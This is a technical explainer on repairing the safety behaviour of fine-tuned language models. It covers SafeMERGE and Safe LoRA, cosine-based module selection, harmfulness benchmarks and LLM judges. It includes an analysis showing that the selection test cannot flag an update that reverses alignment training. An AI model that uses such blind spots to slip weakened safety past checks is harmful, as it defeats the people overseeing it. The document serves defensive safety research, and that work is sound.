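# Merging safety-aligned weights into selected layers of a fine-tuned language model

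## Why merge only some layers of two models?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does one job better. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a chat model on medical questions. The chat model has usually had safety training before its release, so it refuses most requests for help with crime or violence. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful.

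Selective merging repairs such a model after fine-tuning. It needs a second copy of the same chat model, one with extra safety training. It blends that copy's weights into the fine-tuned model where fine-tuning seems to have moved the network away from safety, and leaves the other weights unchanged. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple form of the method, which uses a cosine score to choose the parts to repair and a weighted average to merge them.

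### Blocks, modules and adapters

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks, which share one design but have different weights. Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 blocks and uses 4,096 numbers per token, according to *Survey and Evaluation of Converging Architecture in LLMs* (2024).

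Each block has two parts, attention and an MLP (also called a feed-forward network). Attention moves information between tokens using four weight matrices. The query and key matrices each produce a list of numbers for every token, and the match between one token's query and an earlier token's key sets how much the earlier token counts. The value matrix produces the content to pass along, and the output matrix maps the result back to the original format. The MLP works on each token separately and has three matrices in Llama and Qwen models (*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, 2026). Each of these seven matrices is a module. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP modules hold about two-thirds of a block's weights.

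Full fine-tuning changes every module. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way. They freeze a module's original matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so that the module computes with

W′ = W + γBA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. The factor γ is a fixed scale. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 module at rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. Adding γBA to W once after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original.

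Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Djuhera and colleagues put adapters only on the query and value modules, which together hold about a sixth of the weights in a Llama-2-7B block. Their fine-tuning therefore cannot change any MLP weights, which matters for any claim about where in the model fine-tuning damages safety.

The method involves four models, all with the same architecture:

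| Model | Origin | Llama-2 example |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Pretraining on large amounts of text | Llama-2-7B |
| Aligned | Base model plus instruction and safety training | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Fine-tuned | Aligned model plus a task update, ΔW_f | Chat model with an adapter for school maths |
| Donor | Aligned model plus a safety update, ΔW_s | Chat model with an adapter for refusing harmful requests |

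The base model is compared with the aligned model to estimate which directions in the weights matter for safety, but it contributes no weights to the repair. The donor takes little data to train. Djuhera and colleagues trained candidates on 100 to 2,500 harmful prompts paired with safe responses and kept the safest one, which they could reuse for every later task.

### How harmless training data raises the harmfulness rate

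Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly weakens the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suggested that the model may forget its earlier training, or that the pull towards helpfulness may work against refusal.

Fine-tuning a model on school maths can make it less safe. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for six passes through GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 22.7% to 27.4%, but its share of unsafe responses on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5.0% to 27.8%.

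To measure a harmfulness rate such as 27.8%, researchers have a second language model, the judge, read each prompt in the set with the model's response. The rate is the percentage of responses that the judge labels unsafe. Djuhera and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a successor to the judge that Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described in *Llama Guard*. The original Llama Guard is a Llama-2-7B trained further on three quarters of a set of nearly 14,000 prompts and responses labelled by an expert team, with the rest held back for testing. Its input contains a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's part or the model's. Its output starts with "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the violated categories if the content is unsafe.

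The rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built DirectHarm (in full, DirectHarm4) from 400 requests, 100 each on malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. They picked these categories because fine-tuned models had proved especially likely to comply with such requests. A rate of 27.8% on a set designed to expose this kind of damage is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter it. The requests are blunt and contain no tricks, though, so a well-aligned model should refuse them easily.

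HexPhi is the other benchmark that recurs in this work. Qi and colleagues wrote 30 prompts for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses a version with 300 prompts in 10 categories. The maths fine-tune raised Llama-2's HexPhi score from 2.0% to 16.4%.

Harmfulness rates from different papers cannot be compared directly, even when the scoring is the same, because the same kind of fine-tune can look nearly harmless or quite damaging depending on the text around the request. Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 and counted only the fives. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K for six passes. With a minimal chat template around each prompt, the model's DirectHarm rate rose from 2.75% to 11.0%. With Meta's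 recommended safety prompt in the template during both training and testing, it rose from 0% to 18.1%. When they trained with the minimal template and added the safety prompt only at test time, the rate was 1.1%.

Judges also make mistakes on single responses. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-8B labels some refusals unsafe because they name the harmful topic. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard marked 62 of 400 responses unsafe and a DeepSeek-based judge marked 49, but both marked only 36 of the same responses, so their totals were much closer than their individual verdicts. To guard against such errors, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) require two of three judges to call a response unsafe in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Djuhera and colleagues instead repeated their measurements with a second judge, ShieldGemma-9B.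 For the Llama-2 example, they got a rise from 4.5% to 27.3%, almost the same as the original rise from 5.0% to 27.8%. Chance also affects the results. With 400 prompts and one response to each, the standard error at a rate of 28% is a little over two points. The rise in the Llama-2 example is far too large to put down to chance, but a gap of one or two points between two repair methods could be.

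### What an average of two models does

Merging combines trained models by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. In its simplest form, each weight of the new model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two parents. This usually fails for networks that started from different random weights, because their internal units end up in unrelated orders. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why it can work for models that started from the same pretrained weights: the units keep their roles, and the weights stay close together. For a smooth loss (the error measure that training reduces), the error of the halfway average exceeds the mean of the parents' errors by at most

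(L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' weights and L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Close parents therefore give a child that is roughly as good as their average, or better. Nothing in the bound promises a match for the better parent, and here the better parent differs by task: the fine-tuned model is better at maths and the aligned model is better at refusing.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, applied this average to the whole network:

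θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_aligned + λ θ_fine-tuned

The fine-tuned weights are the aligned weights plus the task update, so merging the whole model gives the aligned weights plus λ times the task update. This shrinks the update by the same factor in every module, so the merge cannot keep the part that helps with maths while dropping the part that harms refusals.

Merging every layer can undo much of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, which raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 77.0%. Merging the whole model with the instruct model reduced accuracy to 65.7%, losing about half of the gain. The DirectHarm rate fell only from 22.1% to 17.7%, still above the instruct model's 14.2%.

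This is the worst GSM8K result of the four models they tested. The same merge lowered the other three models' GSM8K scores by 0.8 to 1.5 points, although Llama-2 lost 8 points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The arithmetic is also in some doubt, because Djuhera and colleagues print a formula that adds half of the instruct weights to all of the fine-tuned weights. Its coefficients sum to 1.5, whereas those of Farn and colleagues sum to 1.

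Farn and colleagues themselves report much better results. They chose λ on validation data and tested three models on four tasks (reasoning, medical dialogue, code and tool use), with three training runs for each combination. The merged models were often nearly as safe as the aligned model, while task scores held steady or improved. Merging whole models therefore does not always reduce task performance, and selective merging has to outperform a well-tuned whole-model merge.

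Another weakness of merging back towards the aligned model is that the aligned model may not be very safe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives unsafe responses to 11.3% of DirectHarm prompts before any fine-tuning, and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct to 18.2%. This is the reason for using a donor with extra safety training.

Merging only selected modules is the proposed way to limit the loss of task skill. A selected module keeps only part of its task update and takes the rest from the donor, while the other modules keep their full task update. Selection helps only if some identifiable modules contribute more than others to the loss of safety. If all modules contributed equally, merging a random half would work as well as merging a chosen half.

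### Two meanings of "layer"

Papers on this subject use "layer" to mean either a block or a module with an adapter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers for its 8B model, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 for its 7B model. Both are counting blocks. Djuhera and colleagues count modules with an adapter, so they give the maximum number of layers open to repair as 64 for the Llama models and 56 for the Qwen models. Each block has two of these modules, the query and the value projection.

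When they report merging 28 layers of Llama-2, they mean 28 of 64 modules, which lie in at least 14 and at most 28 of the 32 blocks. A reader who took "layers" to mean blocks would conclude that the repair changed nearly the whole network. The same number of modules can also contain different numbers of weights. In Llama 3 8B, four query heads share each value head, so a value module is a quarter of the size of a query module.

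### Where weights changed, where safety depends on them, and where repair works

The fact that the method selected a module is not enough to show that safety is located in that module. That conclusion depends on three separate questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

Subtracting the aligned weights from the fine-tuned weights, module by module, shows where fine-tuning changed the model. When only the query and value projections have adapters, all the changes are in those modules because fine-tuning can't change any others.

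Finding the weights that safety behaviour depends on requires a localization experiment, in which researchers disable or alter one part of a model and measure whether it still refuses. Those weights could include MLP modules that fine-tuning never changed.

Where does a repair work? Here one has to merge and then measure both harmfulness and task skill.

The answers can differ because each block's output feeds into the next. If fine-tuning alters a query module in block 10, later blocks receive different inputs, and refusals may fail even though the weights that normally produce them are intact. A donor update in block 20 might restore the refusals without reversing anything in block 10. The weights that fine-tuning changed, the weights that normally produce refusals and the weights whose update restored them would then be in three different places.

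In one comparison, Djuhera and colleagues found that the size of a change is a poor guide to where merging helps. They repaired the maths-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using Euclidean distance, which measures how far weights have moved regardless of direction, instead of the cosine score. GSM8K accuracy dropped to 42.1%, far below the model's 73.8% before any fine-tuning, and 17.4% of its responses on DirectHarm were still unsafe.

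## How does the cosine test choose a layer, and what happens to it?

SafeMERGE uses the cosine test from Safe LoRA, an earlier repair method. Both methods select modules in the same way but then modify them differently.

In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) started from a hypothesis about why fine-tuning harms safety. Turning a base model into a chat model changes each module's weights, and they assume that this change points in directions that matter for safety. A task update that points elsewhere would then be the cause of the damage. Their test measures the mismatch in one module at a time:

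1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get the alignment difference, V = W_aligned − W_base.
2. Multiply V by its transpose (V with rows and columns swapped) and divide by the size of V: C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F. The Frobenius norm, ‖V‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of V.
3. Multiply the task update by C, which gives most weight to the parts of the update that lie along the largest directions of V.
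4. Compute the similarity score, ρ = cos(ΔW_f, CΔW_f), which compares the update before and after step 3.
5. Select the module for repair if ρ is below the threshold τ.

The cosine of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. A score of 1 means multiplying the update by C left its direction unchanged. A low score means the direction changed a lot, which Hsu and colleagues interpret as a sign of danger.

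The formula for ρ contains only weights, so the score can be computed without running the model. Each module gets a single score, which is the same for a maths question as for a request to write malware, and it doesn't measure how the module behaves on either. Djuhera and colleagues blur this point in their introduction, where they describe the test as a comparison between "layer activations" and their projection. Activations are the numbers a layer produces while processing text, so they change with every prompt.

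### A worked example

Suppose a module has two rows and two columns, and V = diag(3, 1), meaning 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The task update has the entries 1 and 2 in its first column and zeros in its second, so the column (1, 2)ᵀ is enough to describe it. Then:

VVᵀ = diag(9, 1)

‖V‖_F = √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16

C ≈ diag(2.85, 0.32)

CΔW_f ≈ (2.85, 0.63)ᵀ

ρ ≈ (1 × 2.85 + 2 × 0.63) / (2.24 × 2.92) ≈ 0.63

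Alignment training mostly changed the first row of this module, and fine-tuning mostly changed the second. With a threshold of 0.7, the cosine test selects this module for repair. An update of (2, 1)ᵀ, which is just as large but mostly changes the first row, would score 0.92, and the module would stay as it is.

### A threshold or a fixed number of modules

Hsu and colleagues also offer a version without a threshold, which ranks the modules by ρ and repairs the K lowest, with K chosen in advance. This version repairs the same number of modules in every fine-tune, even if every score is high, whereas the number repaired under a threshold can vary.

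Neither version determines how much to repair. In their main test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Hsu and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 dialogues with summaries, and a threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 modules. They repaired about 35% of the modules in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and attributed the larger share to that model's weaker alignment. In Llama-2, they repaired 18 modules when harmful examples made up 30% of the data, and 34 at 50%. They repaired every module of a model fine-tuned only on harmful examples, because its updates were unusually far from their projected versions.

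The paper does not state whether one threshold produced the counts of 7, 18 and 34. If it did, the test adapted to the damage automatically. If the counts were set by hand, a user would need to know roughly how bad the training data was, which someone repairing a customer's fine-tuned model may not know.

### Replacing the update or diluting it

Safe LoRA replaces the task update in each selected module with its projected version:

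ΔW_f → CΔW_f

Applying C to an adapter takes one multiplication. Since C(BA) = (CB)A, replacing the factor B with CB is enough, and the adapter keeps its rank. Djuhera and colleagues write that either factor can be multiplied by C, but only B works in general, because C is a square matrix with as many rows as the module. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value module has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, so its C is 1,024 by 1,024 and cannot multiply A, which has 4,096 columns, from the right. For a fully fine-tuned model, Hsu and colleagues apply C to the change that fine-tuning made to the weights.

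Safe LoRA needs no safety data and no further training, but it can only reshape the task update using V. Like a merge with the aligned model, it cannot supply safety training that the aligned model lacks.

SafeMERGE, which appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, brings in a donor instead. In each selected module it computes a weighted average of two updates:

ΔW_f → αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s

Both updates start from the same aligned weights, and α and 1 − α add up to 1. Averaging the updates therefore gives the same result as averaging the module's full weights in the fine-tuned model and the donor.

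In the worked example, suppose the donor's update is (1, 0)ᵀ and α is 0.8. The merged update is

0.8 × (1, 2)ᵀ + 0.2 × (1, 0)ᵀ = (1.0, 1.6)ᵀ

Safe LoRA would have produced (2.85, 0.63)ᵀ, which points about 51 degrees away from the original update, compared with about 5 degrees for the merged one. Safe LoRA also makes the update longer here, because C stretches the first row more than it shrinks the second. SafeMERGE changes the update much less in this example, so it might preserve more of the task skill.

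The merged update would still fail the cosine test, because its score rises only from 0.63 to 0.67 and the threshold is 0.7. The Safe LoRA version scores 0.98. SafeMERGE uses the test only to decide where to merge and does not run it again afterwards. The modules of a safer merged model therefore do not necessarily score well.

The donor's share of the final model is small. For Llama-2, Djuhera and colleagues merge 28 of the 64 modules with α = 0.8. Averaged over all 64, the repaired model keeps 91% of the task update and receives 9% of the donor's. The donor learned its update across all 64 modules together, so only experiments can show whether a fraction of that update, applied to fewer than half of the modules, does anything useful.

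Djuhera and colleagues kept the plain average after trying two more elaborate ways to merge the selected modules. DARE randomly drops some entries of an update and enlarges the rest to compensate. TIES drops the small entries and then resolves conflicts where two updates have opposite signs. DARE gave nearly the same results as the plain average. TIES made Llama-2 safer on the maths task, but in the other tests it mostly returned the model to the task scores it had before fine-tuning.

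### Training the donor

Djuhera and colleagues took the donor's training examples from a public safety collection by Bianchi and colleagues. For each of their four models, they trained four candidates, each with ten passes through the data. The donor has the same kind of adapter as the task, at rank 8 on the query and value projections, so the two adapters match module by module.

The percentages of unsafe responses on DirectHarm were:

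| Safety examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 5.0 | 11.3 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 2,500 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

A few hundred examples give most of the benefit. Beyond 1,000 the rates stop falling, and for the Qwen models they rise. Some of these differences are tiny. For Llama-2, the difference between 1,000 and 2,500 examples is about one response in 400. The rise for Qwen-2.5 is less likely to be chance because it also appears on HexPhi, where the rate goes from 3.1% at 1,000 examples to 5.4% at 2,500.

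Djuhera and colleagues report safety scores for the candidates only on DirectHarm and HexPhi, the two sets they later use to judge the repair. If they picked the safest candidate by those scores, the donor had a small advantage on the final test. The safest candidate is also not always clear. For Qwen-2, training on 500 examples gave the lowest rate on DirectHarm and training on 1,000 gave the lowest on HexPhi, and they do not state which donor they used. In later experiments on telecoms questions, they trained every donor on 1,000 examples.

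A donor has to start from the same aligned model as the fine-tune, so a company that offers four models needs four donors.

### Typical settings

Djuhera and colleagues chose the following settings for models fine-tuned on school maths. They do not give a separate merge weight for Qwen-2.5 on that task, so its row shows the settings from the telecoms experiments and the number of modules merged in the main experiments.

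| Model | Modules with an adapter | τ | α | Modules merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 64 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 28 (44%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 29 (45%) |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 56 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 34 (61%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 56 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 34 (61%) |

In the Qwen models, selective merging alters well over half of the modules that fine-tuning had changed. Qwen-2 has the lowest threshold in the table but the largest share of merged modules (tied with Qwen-2.5), so the same value of τ can select quite different shares of modules in different models. Hsu and colleagues used half the threshold on Llama-2 and selected a quarter as many modules, though after a different fine-tune.

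Raising τ merges the donor into more modules, and lowering α gives it more weight in each. At τ = 1 nearly every module qualifies, so the method becomes an ordinary merge of the fine-tuned model with the donor. Djuhera and colleagues found the best balance with α between 0.6 and 0.9. Weights that didn't add up to 1 generally did worse.

They searched for these values on the same prompts they used for the final scores, which they describe as standard practice because DirectHarm and HexPhi have no separate tuning set. As a check, they repeated the search for the maths-tuned Llama-3.1 on 20% of the data and tested on the other 80%. The best threshold was about 0.7, close to the 0.75 in the table, and the results stayed much the same. This is reassuring, but the check covered only one model and one task. Anyone applying the method to a different model would still have to search for τ and α.

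### Averaging the updates or averaging their factors

The merging formula uses full updates, but a LoRA adapter stores each update as two factors, B and A. The two ways to average adapters give different results.

The first multiplies the factors of each adapter together and then averages the products, exactly as in the formula. The second averages the two B factors, averages the two A factors, and multiplies the averages. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the documentation for a software library, lists factor-by-factor combination as the default for LoRA. With weights α and 1 − α, it gives

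(αB_f + (1 − α)B_s)(αA_f + (1 − α)A_s) = α²ΔW_f + (1 − α)²ΔW_s + α(1 − α)(B_fA_s + B_sA_f)

At α = 0.8, the task update keeps a weight of 0.64 instead of 0.8, and the donor's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.04. The remaining terms pair one adapter's B with the other's A. Neither training run produced those combinations, so there is no reason to expect them to help with maths or refusals. Using the square roots of the weights on each factor would restore the 0.8 and 0.2, but the mixed terms would then have a weight of 0.4, twice the donor's.

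The result also depends on how each adapter happens to factor its update. In the worked example, the task update can be written as B_f = (1, 2)ᵀ times A_f = (1, 0), and the donor's as B_s = (1, 0)ᵀ times A_s = (1, 0). Averaging these factors happens to give the correct column, (1.0, 1.6)ᵀ. Flipping the signs of both donor factors leaves their product, and therefore the donor's behavior, unchanged, but averaging the factors then gives (0.36, 0.96)ᵀ. There is no reason for such signs to match in two separately trained adapters.

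An exact merge can still use the adapter format. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes concatenation, which places the factors of the two adapters side by side instead of adding them. Applying the merging weights to one factor of each adapter makes the product exactly equal to the average in the formula. The resulting adapter is larger, since two updates of rank 8 need rank 16. Adding the merged update directly to the module's weights avoids the need for a larger adapter.

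Djuhera and colleagues do not specify in the paper which way SafeMERGE combines its adapters. They mention Hugging Face's PEFT library only for one of the methods they compare against. Anyone reproducing their results needs to settle this first, because a merge weight of 0.8 produces different merged weights in each case. If the software averaged factors, the best α values they found would apply to that operation and not to the formula as printed.

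### Computing cost

Both repairs take little computation compared with training. SafeMERGE can run without a GPU, and neither method needs gradients or a pass through any data once the adapters exist. The user needs a copy of the base model to compute V, but can load one module at a time. Training the donor takes more computation, at a little over 300 steps for ten passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 32.

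Djuhera and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for the repair grows in proportion to the number of weights in the adapter. That is right for the merge but too low for the test, because V is as large as the whole module. Forming C for one query module of Llama-2 takes about 69 billion multiplications. Computing V(VᵀB) and dividing by ‖V‖_F gives the same answer without forming C, and at rank 8 it takes 256 times fewer multiplications.

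Hsu and colleagues introduced C itself to save time. Their original method used the standard formula for a projection onto the directions that V covers:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Ĉ is slow to compute because its formula contains a matrix inverse. On an Nvidia H100, building Ĉ for one module took 2.17 seconds, while building C took 0.0086 seconds, which is about 250 times faster. But speed is a weak reason to give up the exact projection, because the slow version would still take less than two and a half minutes for 64 modules, and a user has to run it only once for each pair of base and aligned models.

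The faster version, C, also gave somewhat better results. After fine-tuning Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the repaired model's responses for harmfulness from 1 (safest) to 5. The average was 1.055 with C and 1.18 with Ĉ. On MT-Bench, which scores general answer quality out of 10, the model got 6.34 with C and 5.96 with Ĉ. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the results were almost the same, with harmfulness at 1.05 for C and 1.06 for Ĉ, and quality at 6.35 and 6.3. An approximation would not normally beat what it approximates, which suggests that C has a different effect from Ĉ.

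## What does the cosine score measure?

The score ρ compares a task update with a rescaled copy of itself, and the alignment difference V only determines the rescaling. The name "similarity score" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that ρ compares the update with a safety direction. The derivations below are this report's own, but they start from the formulas that Hsu and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues published.

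### The formula, direction by direction

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into simple pieces. For V it gives

V = σ₁u₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each r_j is a pattern in the module's input and each u_j is a pattern in its output. The singular value σ_j ≥ 0 measures how strongly V connects the two. The output patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If V has fewer pieces than the module has rows, extra patterns with σ_j = 0 complete the set.

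Multiplying V by its transpose removes the input patterns and squares the strengths:

VVᵀ = σ₁²u₁u₁ᵀ + σ₂²u₂u₂ᵀ + …

C therefore multiplies the part of an update that lies along u_j by σ_j²/‖V‖_F. Let p_j be the share of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries) along u_j, so that the shares add up to 1. The two quantities that go into the cosine are

⟨ΔW_f, CΔW_f⟩ = ‖ΔW_f‖_F² Σp_jσ_j² / ‖V‖_F

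‖CΔW_f‖_F = ‖ΔW_f‖_F √(Σp_jσ_j⁴) / ‖V‖_F

Dividing the first by the second, and then by ‖ΔW_f‖_F, gives

ρ = Σp_jσ_j² / √(Σp_jσ_j⁴)

The sizes of V and of the update cancel, so doubling either one leaves ρ unchanged. What remains is an average of σ_j² divided by a root-mean-square of σ_j², both weighted by where the update's energy lies. If κ is the coefficient of variation of σ_j² under those weights (the standard deviation divided by the mean), then

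ρ = 1/√(1 + κ²)

The score is therefore 1 when V is equally strong in every direction that the update uses, and it falls as those strengths become more unequal. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to κ ≈ 1.02, so the standard deviation is about as large as the mean. The threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used corresponds to κ ≈ 2.68.

In the worked example, V = diag(3, 1), so the squared strengths are 9 and 1. The update (1, 2)ᵀ has 20% of its energy in the strong direction and 80% in the weak one. The mean of σ² is 2.6 and its standard deviation is 3.2, so κ is 1.23 and ρ is 0.63, as before.

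### A weak direction can score as well as a strong one

If ρ measured agreement with V, it would fall steadily as an update moved from V's strong direction to its weak one. With V = diag(3, 1), it falls and then rises again:

| Update (first column) | Energy in the strong direction | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0)ᵀ | 100% | 1.00 |
| (2, 1)ᵀ | 80% | 0.92 |
| (1, 1)ᵀ | 50% | 0.78 |
| (1, 2)ᵀ | 20% | 0.63 |
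| (1, 3)ᵀ | 10% | 0.60 |
| (1, 10)ᵀ | 1% | 0.81 |
| (0, 1)ᵀ | 0% | 1.00 |

An update that lies wholly along V's weakest direction gets a perfect score, because C shortens it without turning it.

A score of 0.60 is also the lowest any update can get with this V. By Kantorovich's inequality, the minimum is 2σ_max σ_min / (σ_max² + σ_min²), where σ_max and σ_min are V's largest and smallest singular values. With a threshold of 0.6 or less, the method would never repair this module, whatever fine-tuning did to it. If all of V's singular values were equal, every update would score 1.

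The usual interpretation of the score fits a true projection, which keeps the part of an update inside a subspace and deletes the rest. C is not a true projection, because it multiplies different directions by different amounts. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), which describes a related repair method, justifies its similarity test with the orthogonal projection theorem. By this theorem, a vector's projection onto a subspace is the closest approximation to it within that subspace, and the paper infers that an update close to its projection has preserved alignment. The theorem doesn't apply to C. For a true projection, σ_j² in the formula is 1 for the directions it keeps and 0 for the others, so the score is the square root of the share of the update's energy inside the subspace. A threshold of 0.7 then means that about half of the energy must lie inside the subspace.

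C can still be close to a projection if V has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Suppose σ² is 100 in the strong directions and 1 in the rest. An update with a quarter of its energy in the strong directions scores 0.51, and one with half scores 0.71, both close to the square root of the share. As the share shrinks, the score falls until the share is about 1%, then rises again. With a V like this, ρ is a reasonable measure of how much of an update lies in V's strongest directions, except in the rare case of an update wholly in the weak directions, which scores 1.

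### The score cannot be negative

The other failure, which occurs for every V, is that the score is the same for ΔW_f and −ΔW_f. C multiplies each part of an update by zero or a positive number, so the rescaled copy never points against the original and the score lies between 0 and 1.

The update −V undoes everything that alignment training did to a module, because adding it to the aligned module gives back the base module. If V = diag(3, 1), this update has 90% of its energy in the strong direction and scores 0.96, so the test leaves it unchanged. The update +V gets the same score.

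Djuhera and colleagues write that modules merge only when their updates become "sufficiently orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction". But the formula cannot select a module for having an update opposed to that direction. If an update is fully orthogonal, with no component in any direction that V uses, then CΔW_f = 0 and the cosine is 0/0, which is undefined.

Treating V as a single direction would not fix this. Hsu and colleagues describe V in their rationale as a vector in the space of all possible weight matrices. Projecting an update onto the line through V gives a multiple of V. The cosine between the update and its projection is the absolute value of cos(ΔW_f, V), which is still 1 when the update is −V. The test would have to use cos(ΔW_f, V) itself to register opposition, since that value is −1 for the same update.

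A similarity measure that ignores sign can fail to distinguish a model that learned preferences from one that did not. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) trained a small Qwen model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and a control on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half of them. On new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. Altaf then measured how far the 16 strongest output directions of two updates overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.28 between two runs trained on the real preferences and 0.27 between one such run and the control. The ordinary signed cosine for the same comparisons was 0.084 and 0.040. The overlap measure is not ρ, but it also ignores sign.

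The score also does not measure which inputs the module responds to, because the patterns r_j cancel when V is multiplied by its transpose. In the worked example, moving the entries 1 and 2 from the first column to the second leaves ρ at 0.63, although the module would then respond to a different input. Refusal depends on the request, so the inputs that trigger a change should matter.

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing inputs but still ignores sign. It builds true projections for both the input and output sides, using enough of V's strongest directions to cover 95% of its energy. It keeps the part of a task update that lies inside both sets of directions and shrinks the rest. An update of −V would pass almost unchanged, because at least 95% of its energy lies inside both sets.

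Their method nevertheless worked well in their tests. They fine-tuned two small models on 19,000 ordinary instruction examples and 1,000 unsafe ones, then measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests. The repair cut this rate from 60.6% to 1.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 48.9% to 1.4% for Gemma-3-4B. If fine-tuning had done its damage by reversing V, a repair that preserves −V should have failed. The test's inability to distinguish V from −V may therefore matter little for some real fine-tunes, though it would matter to anyone relying on the test to catch a deliberate attempt to reverse alignment.

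### How much of the score comes from V alone

A random update has nothing to do with maths or safety, so its score shows what the test returns when the fine-tune contributes no information. Such an update spreads its energy almost evenly over the d output directions of the module. Each p_j is then close to 1/d, and

ρ_random ≈ Σσ_j² / √(d Σσ_j⁴)

Only V appears on the right-hand side. Two modules can therefore get very different scores from equally meaningless updates.

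The size of this effect depends on the singular values of V in real models. Altaf measured them for seven pairs of base and instruct models and reported the participation ratio, (Σσ_j²)²/Σσ_j⁴. This is roughly the number of directions that carry V's energy, and Altaf gives it as a share of the maximum possible rank. For a module with no more rows than columns, which includes the query and value modules considered here, the square root of that share is ρ_random:

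| Model | Participation ratio of V | Approximate score of a random update |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.321 | 0.57 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.239 | 0.49 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.375 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.657 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.299 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.442 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.405 | 0.64 |

The ratios are averages over all attention and MLP modules, so the last column is only a rough guide to query and value modules. But the spread is wide enough that, at a threshold of 0.7, a random update would fail the test in a typical module of six of these models and pass it in the seventh. These scores are also close to the thresholds of 0.65 to 0.75 that Djuhera and colleagues found best for their four models.

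The score also depends on the module's shape. If V were noise, with d rows and k columns, a random update would score about √(k/(d + k)). That is 0.71 for a square module and 0.89 for a value module of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns. In that case, a threshold of 0.75 would select all 32 of the model's query modules and none of its value modules. Djuhera and colleagues merged 29 modules at that threshold, which is close to 32. This may be a coincidence, since a real V is not noise, and splitting the 29 modules by type would be an easy way to check.

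Measured spectra also suggest that query modules should score lower. In a Qwen2.5-0.5B base model that Altaf fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions, the stable rank of the weight changes (their total energy divided by the energy in the strongest direction) was 3.2% of its maximum for query modules and 25.1% for value modules. The stable rank was about 30 in both cases, but a query module in this model has 896 output directions and a value module has 128, and the score of a random update depends on the stable rank as a share of its maximum. Like V, these changes come from turning a base model into an instruction-following one, but with much less training than a released chat model receives.

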